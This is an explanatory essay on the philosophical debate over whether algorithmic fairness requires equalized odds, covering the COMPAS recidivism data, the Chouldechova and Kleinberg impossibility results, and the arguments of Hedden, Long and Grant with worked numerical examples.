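# David Gray Grant's exchange with Brian Hedden, Robert Long and other critics of equalized odds

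## Equal error rates, calibration and why they conflict

Equalized odds is a proposed fairness criterion for algorithms and other procedures that sort people into two classes, such as high risk and low risk. It requires each kind of error, false positives and false negatives, to occur at the same rate in every relevant group. Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, and Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argue that fairness does not require equalized odds. David Gray Grant replied in 2023 that it does, provided the criterion measures errors against the right thing. All three start from a dispute over software used in American courts.

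### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Officials in many US jurisdictions consult it when deciding on pretrial release, sentencing or parole. Its questionnaire does not ask about race.

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as recidivism. It treats a score of 1 to 4, which COMPAS labels "low", as a prediction of no recidivism, and any higher score as a prediction of recidivism. The counts were as follows.

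| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk score among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Low-risk score among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| New arrest among those with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

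ProPublica based its charge of bias on the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a lower-risk score, by a similar margin.

Northpointe, which then sold COMPAS, pointed to the last row and argued that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica reviewed the argument and stood by its findings. In a separate reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp examined whether COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same likelihood of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. This was roughly true. In the low category, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants had a new arrest, compared with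 53% and 56% in the medium category and 73% and 75% in the high category. Once the researchers' statistical model contained the COMPAS score, adding the defendant's race did not significantly improve its predictions.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged COMPAS's three risk categories into two. This objection is a weaker defense of COMPAS than they suggest. When they counted only the high category as a positive prediction, the false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

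The data record arrests rather than crimes, and policing may differ by race. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also reports a processing error that inflated the two-year recidivism rate for the whole sample from 36.2% to 45.1%. The 51% and 39% in the table are therefore probably too high. The same reanalysis found that the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which are the rates the philosophers argue about.

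### The criteria

We can state the competing demands exactly with some notation. Let Y = 1 if a person is actually positive (here, has a new arrest) and Y = 0 if not. Let Ŷ = 1 if the procedure classifies the person as positive. Let S be the person's risk score, now on a scale from 0 to 1, and let G be the person's group. Pr(A | B) is the probability of A given B or, in a finite population, the share of the Bs that are A.

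- The false positive rate (FPR) of a group g is the share of its actually negative members whom the procedure wrongly classifies as positive: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g).
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of its actually positive members whom the procedure wrongly classifies as negative: Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = g).
- Standard equalized odds requires both rates, measured against what later happens, to be the same for every group.
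- Calibration within groups requires that, in every group, the share of people with a given risk score who turn out positive equal that score: Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the name "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They defined it as the requirement that the prediction be statistically independent of group membership, given the true outcome. They proposed it as an improvement on demographic parity, which requires a procedure to accept the same proportion of each group. Demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the proportion of members who are actually positive, while equalized odds always allows one. They also thought equalized odds rightly put the burden of poor prediction on the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better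 data.

Both criteria are appealing. Under equalized odds, people who behaved alike should have had the same chance of a given classification, whatever their group. Calibration requires a score of 0.7 to be the same evidence about a person from any group. Without it, a judge who read every 0.7 the same way would misjudge one of the groups.

The two kinds of rate are easy to mix up because both count false positives and differ only in the denominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* wrongly defines the false positive rate as a share of the people *predicted* to have the trait. With that denominator, the COMPAS figures would be 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants, reversing the disparity ProPublica reported.

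Hedden states every criterion in terms of expected percentages, since a fair procedure can produce unequal error rates in a particular sample through bad luck. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so the defense of COMPAS shows at most that each score goes with about the same rearrest rate in both groups. This is a weaker condition than requiring scores to match rearrest rates, but Hedden allows that fairness may require only this much, and that the further match is a matter of accuracy.

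### Why the two demands collide

The base rate p is the share of a group that is actually positive. The procedure classifies a person as positive if their risk score is at or above the decision threshold. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive classifications that are correct, shown for COMPAS in the last row of the table.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tied these together in one identity:

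FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting. In a group of n people, pn are actually positive, and the procedure correctly classifies pn(1 − FNR) of them as positive. For every correct positive classification there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, so multiplying pn(1 − FNR) by that ratio gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who are actually negative gives the false positive rate.

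For black defendants in Broward County, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, which multiply to a false positive rate of 44.9%. For white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which give 23.5%. The first factor depends only on the base rate. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups, at the 61% and 37% that ProPublica found for all defendants together, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Lowering the rate for black defendants to 26% without changing the PPV would have made the false negative rates unequal, because the tool would have had to miss 62% of the black defendants who went on to a new arrest, against 37% of the white ones.

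Chouldechova's impossibility result is that if the positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in both groups and the base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The usual statement allows two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction, but the second is stricter than the algebra requires. A procedure that never produces a false positive, which is rare in practice, has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, and its false negative rates can be equal without being zero.

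Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for actually positive people in each group, and the same average score for actually negative people in each group. A method of assigning scores can meet all three only if every case can be predicted perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Nearly meeting all three likewise requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

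Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three fairness criteria at once, but they do not guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is possible by giving everyone the same score, which meets all three criteria but is useless. A more informative score can still produce unequal error rates when base rates are equal, and Hedden's example of people and coins relies on this.

Neither theorem quite shows that calibration within groups rules out equalized odds. Chouldechova's concerns the PPV, which can differ between groups even when the scores are calibrated. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores, not error rates at a threshold. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that calibrated scores can sometimes yield equal error rates at a single cutoff for both groups. An invented example with a decision threshold of 0.5 shows how.

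| | Group A (70 people) | Group B (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40 of 70 (57%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| People above the threshold | 30 with score 0.8; 24 are positive | 20 with score 0.6; 12 are positive |
| People below the threshold | 40 with score 0.4; 16 are positive | 40 with score 0.2; 8 are positive |
| False positive rate | 6 of 30 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

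In this example, standard equalized odds holds even though the base rates are far apart, every score is calibrated, and both groups face the same threshold. But a positive classification is still right 80% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B, and the average score of people who are actually negative is 0.48 in group A and 0.28 in group B.

Long claims that a calibrated predictor with a uniform threshold will give the group with the higher base rate the higher false positive rate, which he calls the "central impossibility." This is too strong, because the result tends to occur but is not mathematically guaranteed. It did occur with COMPAS. Chouldechova found that the COMPAS scores were approximately calibrated and that both error rates differed between groups across the range of possible cutoffs, including the stricter ones that ProPublica's critics preferred. Equalizing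 the error rates of such a tool would require something like the method Hardt and colleagues devised, which applies different thresholds to different groups, sometimes with randomization.

### Hedden, Long and Grant

The theorems do not establish which demand should give way. ProPublica reported them under the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend anything, but concluded that almost any assignment of risk scores is open to natural criticism as biased. If fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that anyone who classifies people from groups with different base rates will usually be unfair to somebody. But fairness may not require both.

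Hedden and Long both take the second way out and keep calibration. Hedden examines eleven statistical criteria from the literature and argues that none is necessary for fairness, "except perhaps calibration", because a plainly fair algorithm can violate all the rest. He still allows that unequal error rates may be *evidence* that something is wrong with an algorithm. Long focuses on the false positive rate and argues that fair treatment depends on appropriate decision thresholds, which equalizing false positive rates would distort. Neither defends COMPAS. Long says that rejecting ProPublica's measure does not make the use of the tool fair, and Hedden attributes much of the possible unfairness to background social conditions and to how people use predictions.

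Grant knew this line of argument early, having been the commentator on a draft of Long's paper at an information ethics roundtable at Northeastern University in April 2019. Grant had taken a doctorate in philosophy at MIT in 2018 and was then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. Long, then in the philosophy department at New York University, dated his preprint 5 May 2020. Both critics' papers appeared in journals in 2021, Hedden's in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and Long's in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. Hedden's paper cites Long's as an unpublished manuscript. By July 2021 Grant was presenting a defense of equalized odds at conferences. *Synthese* published it in 2023 as "Equalized Odds is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness".

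Grant's defense of equalized odds went against the trend in the field. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), which cites Grant, Hedden and Long, describes calibration within groups as the criterion that has "retained a normative edge". Neither Hedden nor Long appears to have answered Grant in print.

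## Hedden's people-and-coins example and Grant's reply

Hedden looks for an algorithm that everyone should agree is fair, then checks which criteria it violates, instead of assessing the criteria one by one on their merits. For any statistical criterion C, the argument is as follows:

1. A certain algorithm is perfectly fair.
2. That algorithm can violate C.
3. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate C, then C is not necessary for fairness.
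4. So C is not necessary for fairness.

Step 3 only states what "necessary" means, so a defender of equalized odds has to deny either that the algorithm is fair or that it violates the criterion. Hedden uses coins because hardly any algorithm that predicts crime or job performance is uncontroversially fair.

### The coins

Each person in a population receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins have different biases. A coin's bias is its objective chance of landing heads, which doesn't depend on anyone's evidence or beliefs, and each coin has a label that gives its bias correctly. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, the positive outcome. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. To remove the effect of luck, Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly in proportion to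 their biases.

| | Room A (20 people) | Room B (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 with bias 0.75; 9 land heads | 10 with bias 0.6; 6 land heads |
| Predicted tails | 8 with bias 0.125; 1 lands heads | 10 with bias 0.4; 4 land heads |
| Base rate | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
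| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |

Both error rates are higher in room B, so the algorithm violates standard equalized odds. It also violates every other criterion on Hedden's list of eleven except calibration within groups. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results cannot explain the violations.

Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair. He is concerned with unfairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership, by which he roughly means that membership causes or explains how someone is treated. Here the room affects neither the coin nor the score. The label is plainly the right thing to look at, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. In a guest post for the philosopher Kevin Dorst's blog, Hedden calls the judgment that the algorithm is fair "bedrock". He also thinks the example rules out the fallback position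 that unequal error rates always count somewhat against an algorithm's fairness without settling the matter, because nothing counts against the fairness of a perfectly fair algorithm.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* gives three answers to the objection that predictions can't treat anyone unfairly if they lead to no action. First, anyone who raises this objection accepts that the algorithm is fair. Second, some philosophers hold that a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if nobody acts on it. Third, we could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions without making the procedure unfair to the people in either room.

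### Clear cases and close calls

Room B has more errors because its coins are harder to call. A prediction of heads for a coin with bias 0.75 has a 25% chance of being wrong, against 40% for a coin with bias 0.6. We can write this dependence down. If the scores are calibrated, n(s) is the number of people in a group with score s, and t is the decision threshold, then the expected numbers of errors and of actual positives and negatives give:

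FPR = [sum of n(s)(1 − s) over scores at or above t] / [sum of n(s)(1 − s) over all scores]

FNR = [sum of n(s)s over scores below t] / [sum of n(s)s over all scores]

For room A, the false positive rate is (12 × 0.25) / (12 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.875), or 3/10. For room B, it is (10 × 0.4) / (10 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6), or 4/10. Both calculations use the same threshold, and only the distribution of scores differs.

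This is the problem of infra-marginality, which Hedden traces to work by Ayres on police searches. A marginal case is one close to the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who brought the idea into the debate about algorithms, hold that fairness means treating marginal cases alike, so the least suspicious black person an algorithm flags should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the procedure holds both to the same standard.

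Hedden then gives a version without coins. He imagines an algorithm that predicts loan default or reoffending from ordinary features, where anyone who receives a score of x has probability x of defaulting or reoffending. People may have come to have those features through injustice. If the same people are randomly assigned to two rooms, the algorithm can again violate every criterion except calibration, depending on who ends up where. Hedden argues that even if people have suffered injustice in the past, the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly because of which room they are in.

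### Why Hedden keeps calibration

Calibration holds in the coin example because the score is the coin's chance of landing heads. This does not show that calibration is necessary for fairness, and Hedden acknowledges in his blog post that some other fair algorithm might violate it. His argument for calibration is that if the same score is different evidence about people from different groups, the algorithm seems to treat them differently because of their group.

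Hedden is less sure how calibration fits with the idea that an algorithm should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that everyone in room A has a coin with bias 0.1 and everyone in room B has one with bias 0.3. The only way to give calibrated scores is to base them on the room. Hedden says this may be a genuine dilemma, but if one requirement has to go, he would rather give up blindness to group membership.

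The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Hu that an imperfect algorithm cannot be calibrated for every possible group, so its scores do not mean the same thing whatever group a person belongs to. The people whose coins will land heads are an extreme example, because all of them are positive, including those with a score of 0.6. Calibration therefore has to be limited to certain groups, which will matter for equalized odds too.

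Hedden deliberately limits his conclusion to predictions and does not extend it to the decisions people base on them. He accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, such as reliance on a proxy for race, though the strength of that evidence depends partly on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. He does not claim that rooms are much like races. Race shapes people's features and behavior and is the basis of historical oppression. He also concedes that real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar distributions of risk than his two rooms. None of this affects the logic of his argument, since a single possible case is enough to show that a condition is not necessary.

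### Grant's revised criterion

Grant replies by changing what counts as an error. He compares a classification with whether the person is in fact qualified for the treatment at the time of the decision, not with what later happens. He uses "qualified" for burdens as well as benefits, so a defendant can be qualified for detention.

Let Q = 1 if a person is qualified for a treatment and Q = 0 if not, and let Ŷ = 1 if the procedure classifies the person as qualified. Grant's revised equalized odds requires both of these probabilities to be the same for every relevant group g:

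- Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Q = 0, G = g), the expected share of unqualified people whom the procedure classifies as qualified;
- Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Q = 1, G = g), the expected share of qualified people whom it classifies as unqualified.

Qualifications come in two kinds. A dispositional qualification is a present tendency, such as a low objective chance of reoffending, which might qualify a defendant for release. A categorical qualification is a fact that either holds or does not, such as whether someone committed the crime for which they are on trial. In both cases, the person's status is already settled when the decision is made. The bank robber Willie Sutton, whose memoir Grant quotes, is an example of someone with a tendency to reoffend. He enjoyed robbing banks so much that a week or two after one robbery he would be looking for the next. A court that judged him likely to reoffend would have been right at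 the time, even if an accident had then prevented him from ever robbing again.

The probabilities in the criterion are objective chances too. Hedden reads them that way for coin flips, but where no chance process is involved he prefers the probabilities that a reasonable person familiar with the algorithm would assign. Grant thinks objective chances suffice in every case. Although a person's qualification is fixed, how the procedure will classify that person is a matter of chance. This is true even if the algorithm is deterministic, because hardware can malfunction and chance affects how people collect and process the data.

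One consequence is that a procedure can be unfair even when no one is in a position to know it. Grant accepts this and notes that other philosophers also hold that procedural fairness can depend on facts beyond the decision maker's evidence.

### The case for it

Grant supports the criterion with judgments about cases, and these judgments depend partly on what a decision maker does with a classification. In one case, researchers have an algorithm's predictions about poor claimants. Hedden suggests that predictions can be unfair even if nobody acts on them. Grant accepts that the researchers might wrong the claimants just by believing the predictions, but replies that whether anyone believes a prediction is not intrinsic to the algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia also credits Grant and Mayson with the point that a higher false positive rate for black inmates seems unfair to them if a positive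 classification leads to incarceration, but not if it leads to beneficial services.

Grant also points to what he calls evidentiary unfairness. Social disadvantage tends to make people look unqualified even when they are qualified. Some accepted risk factors for reoffending in effect measure a person's economic opportunities, so a court that relies on them will presumably judge a low-risk defendant from a marginalized group to be riskier than an equally low-risk defendant from a privileged background. Employers who look at the prestige of an applicant's university, and lenders who look at wealth, can make the same mistake. The revised criterion is well suited to this complaint because it compares how likely equally qualified members of different groups are to be misjudged.

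Di Bello and O'Neil, whom Grant cites, defend a similar idea for criminal trials. Under their principle of "equal protection", no innocent defendant should face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants with comparable charges. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that this principle avoids many of the counterexamples to equal error rates but gives the wrong result in some common situations.

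These considerations support equalized odds but do not explain why fairness requires it. Grant says a full defense would have to investigate that question, which he leaves aside, and he points to work by Castro for one possible answer. He also observes that the intuitions favoring equalized odds are especially strong when the group that does worse is socially marginalized. Neither group in Hedden's rooms example is marginalized.

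### The reply applied to the coins

Suppose that being qualified means holding a coin with a bias above 0.5. Room A has 12 qualified people and 8 unqualified people, and room B has 10 of each. The algorithm classifies all 40 correctly, so both of Grant's error rates are zero in both rooms. Three people in room A and four in room B were predicted heads and got tails, but those predictions are not errors on this measure, because their coins were more likely to land heads. So even if the algorithm is as fair as Hedden says, it does not violate the revised criterion.

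Grant adds that switching to categorical qualifications would not help Hedden. The relevant objective chances would then all be 0% or 100%, so nobody could construct a case structured like the coin example. Even if someone could, he says, the algorithm would still classify everyone correctly.

Grant's reply is only a limited defense of equalized odds. It leaves Hedden's conclusion about the standard criterion untouched and offers a new version that Grant presents as immune to objections to the old one. The change is not arbitrary, since *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) also distinguishes the observed outcome from the "moral ground truth", meaning whatever justifies treating people unequally. But the new criterion differs from the one ProPublica used. Some of the defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives may have had a high chance of reoffending. If a 50% chance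 qualifies someone for detention, then a defendant with a 60% chance who would never have reoffended is not a false positive in Grant's sense. The revised criterion therefore will not satisfy anyone who thinks such defendants are the ones with a grievance.

Grant's defense also relies on a contested idea about chance. Hedden notes that human behavior is not normally chancy in the way coin flips are. If a defendant's objective chance of reoffending were always 0 or 1, depending on what the defendant was going to do, Grant's criterion would give the same error rates as the standard one in cases like COMPAS. Grant points to philosophical accounts on which large-scale events have chances between 0 and 1 even in a deterministic world, and to medicine, where probabilistic generalizations are the rule. His defense requires some account of that kind to be true, but not any particular one.

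### When the algorithm cannot see the chances

Grant's reply works because the labels reveal exactly what makes people qualified. Real procedures rarely have such labels. *People are not coins* (2022), by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues, raises a related objection to Hedden's example, which is that the algorithm reads each person's chance directly instead of inferring it from data about other people. Fleisher answers in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that the example is easy to repair if the coins come from factory runs in which every coin has the same bias, and each coin is labeled according to how earlier coins from its run landed. If those labels are accurate, Grant's reply still works, since they reveal the chances. The reply faces problems when the evidence is good but incomplete, as two invented variants of Hedden's example show.

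In one variant, the only change is that someone has already flipped the coins and covered them with cups. The algorithm reads the labels and predicts which coins are lying heads up. Whether a coin is heads up is now a settled fact, so being heads up is a categorical qualification, with a chance of 0 or 1. But the algorithm still has only the labels to go on, so it makes the same predictions as before, and the error rates are again 3/10 against 4/10 and 1/10 against 4/10, this time on Grant's own measure. His claim that no analogous case exists is true only of an algorithm that has access to the chances, and a jury has no such access to whether the defendant committed the crime.

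The other variant is a version of Hedden's example with ordinary features. Each defendant has an objective chance of reoffending of either 0.9 or 0.1, and only a chance above 0.5 qualifies someone for detention. The algorithm cannot observe these chances. It gives risk scores based on ordinary features and recommends detention when the score is above 0.5. The defendants were then assigned to rooms at random, with this result:

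| | Room A (16 defendants) | Room B (16 defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for detention | 8 with score 0.8: 7 have chance 0.9, 1 has chance 0.1 | 8 with score 0.6: 5 have chance 0.9, 3 have chance 0.1 |
| Recommended for release | 8 with score 0.2: 1 has chance 0.9, 7 have chance 0.1 | 8 with score 0.4: 3 have chance 0.9, 5 have chance 0.1 |
| Unqualified for detention but recommended for it | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
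| Qualified for detention but recommended for release | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms. For example, among defendants in room A with a score of 0.8, the average chance of reoffending is (7 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.8. Half the defendants in each room are qualified for detention, and the algorithm does not use room membership. Yet it violates Grant's revised criterion because infra-marginality recurs at the level of the features, which separate high-chance from low-chance defendants more cleanly in room A than in room B.

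Whether Grant's reply works against Hedden's version with ordinary features depends on what "probability" means in that version. If each score equals the person's objective chance, nobody is misclassified and the reply succeeds. If each score is the probability given the person's known features, which is closer to what a real risk tool could offer, the reply fails unless Grant can add to it.

Grant could calculate the expected error rates before the random assignment to rooms. Both rooms would then have the same expected rates, since both are equally likely to receive the hard cases. But this would also save standard equalized odds from the original coin example, so Grant would not have needed a new criterion to answer Hedden. Randomly dividing those 40 coins into two rooms of 20 would produce Hedden's exact arrangement about once in 138 billion attempts, and before the division the expected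 rates are equal on the standard measure too.

Restricting equalized odds to socially significant groups has the same drawback. The restriction fits Grant's point about evidentiary unfairness, because poverty can make someone look riskier than they are, while being in room B does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers disagree about whether artificial groups can show what fairness requires between real ones. If they cannot, Hedden's example does not count against the standard criterion either.

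Grant's remaining option is to accept that the algorithm in the table is unfair. This is consistent with his view that fairness can depend on facts nobody can discover, and he could point out that low-chance defendants in room B were wrongly recommended for detention three times as often as those in room A. Hedden would answer that this is bad luck, since none of these defendants would have received a different score in the other room. The covered coins make Grant's position harder to defend, because he would have to say that predicting from the labels is fair to both rooms before the flip and unfair to room B afterwards, although the people, labels and predictions are the same.

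## Long's case against equal false positive rates and how far Grant answers it

Long disagrees with Grant more directly than Hedden does, because Long and Grant both ask what makes a decision procedure fair. Hedden confines his argument to predictions, while Long's is about decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant or give a paper a B. Long focuses on false positive rates but thinks similar arguments apply to false negative rates.

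### Thresholds and the weight of errors

Decisions based on uncertain predictions expose people to a risk of error. According to Long, a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of the people who bear that risk, and the decision threshold reflects this weighting. For example, a court that thinks needless detention is very bad will require a high probability of reoffending before it detains anyone.

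The simplest model uses expected value. Let p be the probability that a defendant is actually positive, and let TP, FP, TN and FN now stand for the values of a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative. Then:

Expected value of detaining = p × TP + (1 − p) × FP

Expected value of releasing = (1 − p) × TN + p × FN

Detention has the higher expected value when p is above

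p* = (TN − FP) / [(TN − FP) + (TP − FN)]

TN − FP is the harm of detaining someone needlessly, and TP − FN is the harm of releasing someone who goes on to reoffend. If the first harm is three times as bad as the second, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

Long does not insist on this model. Needless detention may violate a right as well as cause harm, errors also affect families and the public, and a decision maker may reasonably be averse to risk. His argument requires only that a threshold reflects some view of how bad one error is compared with the other.

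Long thinks calibration matters because miscalibrated scores can have the same effect as setting different thresholds for different groups. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 goes with an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, and a judge who does not know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. A black defendant who scores 8 then has a 40% chance of being someone the court had no need to detain, compared with 20% for a white defendant with the same score. The effect is the same as if the judge had accurate scores and openly detained black defendants at 6 and white defendants at 8. That would treat the needless detention of black defendants as less serious, which would be unfair whatever the base rates were. Long concludes that once the thresholds are right, fairness requires calibration. Calibration is not sufficient, however, because a calibrated tool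 can be needlessly inaccurate, or someone may have chosen it to harm a group.

Long accepts that thresholds may differ when errors harm one group more. Pretrial detention may well be worse for black defendants and their communities. If needless detention were four times as bad for them as a wrongful release, and three times as bad for others, the threshold for detaining them should be 0.8 instead of 0.75. This justification would hold even if the base rates were equal. Equalizing false positive rates also tends to require different thresholds when base rates differ, but for a reason that has nothing to do with anyone's interests.

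Long separates the two reasons by imagining officials who use COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize false positive rates, they would have to set a higher threshold for black defendants, and so refuse money to some of them while giving it to white defendants with the same risk. Long thinks fairness gives the officials no reason to do this, whereas it would give them at least some reason if unequal false positive rates were unfair in themselves.

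### Filbert's complaint

In Long's main example, a fallible teacher grades papers from two discussion sections. Every paper truly deserves an A or a B, and a B counts as the positive classification. The teacher uses the same rubric for both sections, and 80% of the Bs in each are correct. Long does not give the figures in the last two rows of the table, but they follow from his numbers.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
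|---|---|---|
| True A papers and true B papers | 20 and 10 | 10 and 20 |
| Correct Bs | 8 of 10 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| True A papers that get a B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| True B papers that get an A | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct As | 18 of 20 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote a true A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a true A student in section 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section. A grade of B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1.

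Long's general argument has three premises. First, a higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to another group. Second, if an inequality gives them no such reason, they have no complaint of procedural unfairness based on it. Third, if no member has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group. To support the first premise, Long changes the grading example so that the teacher is slightly harsher in section 1, where 12 papers now get Bs and only 75% of those Bs are correct. Filbert should now prefer section 2, because a B there is less likely to be wrong, even though section 2's false positive rate is still 40%, compared with 15% in section 1.

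Long describes the rubric in his example as calibrated, but an A is correct 90% of the time in section 1 and only 60% of the time in section 2. By his own standard, an A should be equally reliable in both sections. The flaw is easy to repair. Suppose each section has 90 papers, with true As and Bs in the same proportions as before, and 80% of the As and 80% of the Bs the teacher gives in each section are correct. The teacher then gives Bs to 4 of the 60 true A papers in section 1 (7%) and 14 of the 30 in section 2 (47%). If false positive rates measured unfairness, Filbert would have an even stronger complaint in this version, so the repair does not harm Long's argument.

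It is less clear that 20% is Filbert's risk. That figure is the chance that a B is wrong once a student has received it, whereas Filbert asks how likely a true A paper was to get a B. Hu's objection to calibration, which *Does calibration mean what they say it means* sets out in full, applies here too. Bs might be wrong 20% of the time in Filbert's section but 50% of the time among students who write as tersely as he does, and calibration by section does not show which figure applies to him. The same problem affects error rates, so Filbert cannot simply claim that his risk was 40% either.

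*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* gives a better reason to reject the complaint: the teacher would have given Filbert's paper the same grade in the other section. This reason does not depend on any figure for his risk. But the article also points out that we can discount examples like this one, because the sections have no social importance and students end up in them at random.

### Equality of opportunity

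A defender of equal false positive rates may say that people who will not be rearrested should all face the same risk of detention, whatever their race. Long thinks this is appealing because it resembles a different kind of case, in which we know who belongs to which category. Suppose a caving trip is unsafe for people over six feet tall. We know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but 30 of these 150 people must stay behind. The fair method is a lottery that gives everyone in this group a 20% chance of exclusion (Long's preprint says 25%, an arithmetical slip). Giving the men a higher chance would be unfair, and the share of eligible men excluded is calculated in the same way as a false positive rate.

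A court cannot hold such a lottery, because it does not know which defendants will stay out of trouble. It has to treat people fairly based on what it has reason to believe. In Long's view, the court can equalize the false positive rates only by using different thresholds, which increases the total harm from errors.

Grant allows that a procedure can be unfair in ways nobody could know. He cites Holly Smith's argument that moral theories tied to an agent's own beliefs can't explain our duty to gather evidence before acting. Long can answer this because he holds that people can complain about a procedure that exposes them to more risk of error than necessary, which gives a court a reason to look for better evidence. But if a court has already done everything it can to find evidence, Long would say it acts fairly if it weighs the remaining risks properly, while Grant thinks it may still be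 unfair.

Long's argument is more moderate than the abstract of his published article, which calls false positive rate equality "morally irrelevant". He accepts that needless detentions may do more harm in a community that already has many of them, and that other people may draw damaging conclusions from a high false positive rate. Both would be reasons to raise the threshold for that community. Unequal rates can also indicate miscalibration. He thinks the measure seems plausible in the COMPAS case because the group with the higher base rate is also the disadvantaged one, so equalizing the rates happens to help the people who most need protection.

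### Grant's criterion and the grades

The algorithm in Hedden's coin example satisfies Grant's revised criterion, but Long's teacher does not. Each paper deserves an A or a B before the teacher reads it, so the grade it deserves is what Grant calls a categorical qualification. Filbert's paper is misclassified on Grant's measure too, and the false positive rates are still 10% and 40%. Grant therefore has to say that the teacher is unfair to section 2, unless he limits his criterion to socially significant groups. As with Hedden's rooms, that limit would also protect the standard criterion from the counterexample.

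A hypothetical teacher who satisfies equalized odds gives Bs to 10% of true A papers and 80% of true B papers in both sections. In section 1, the results are the same as for Long's teacher, and 80% of Bs are correct. In section 2, 1 of the 10 true A papers and 16 of the 20 true B papers get a B, so 16 of 17 Bs are correct, or about 94%. Long reasons from the chance that a B is wrong, which implies that a student with a B in section 1 should wish to have been in section 2. Yet the grading does not seem unfair to section 1, where a true A paper is as likely to be misjudged as in section 2.

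We would expect these results from any teacher who applied one rubric the same way to both sections, if good papers were equally easy to recognize in each. Different base rates alone therefore do not explain the error rates of Long's teacher, who recognizes 80% of true B papers in both sections but misjudges true A papers four times as often in section 2. Either the true A papers in section 2 look more like B papers, or the teacher is treating the sections differently. The comparison is slightly unfair to Long, because the invented teacher makes 5 mistakes in section 2 while Long's makes 8, and the invented teacher may be appealing partly because of this greater accuracy.

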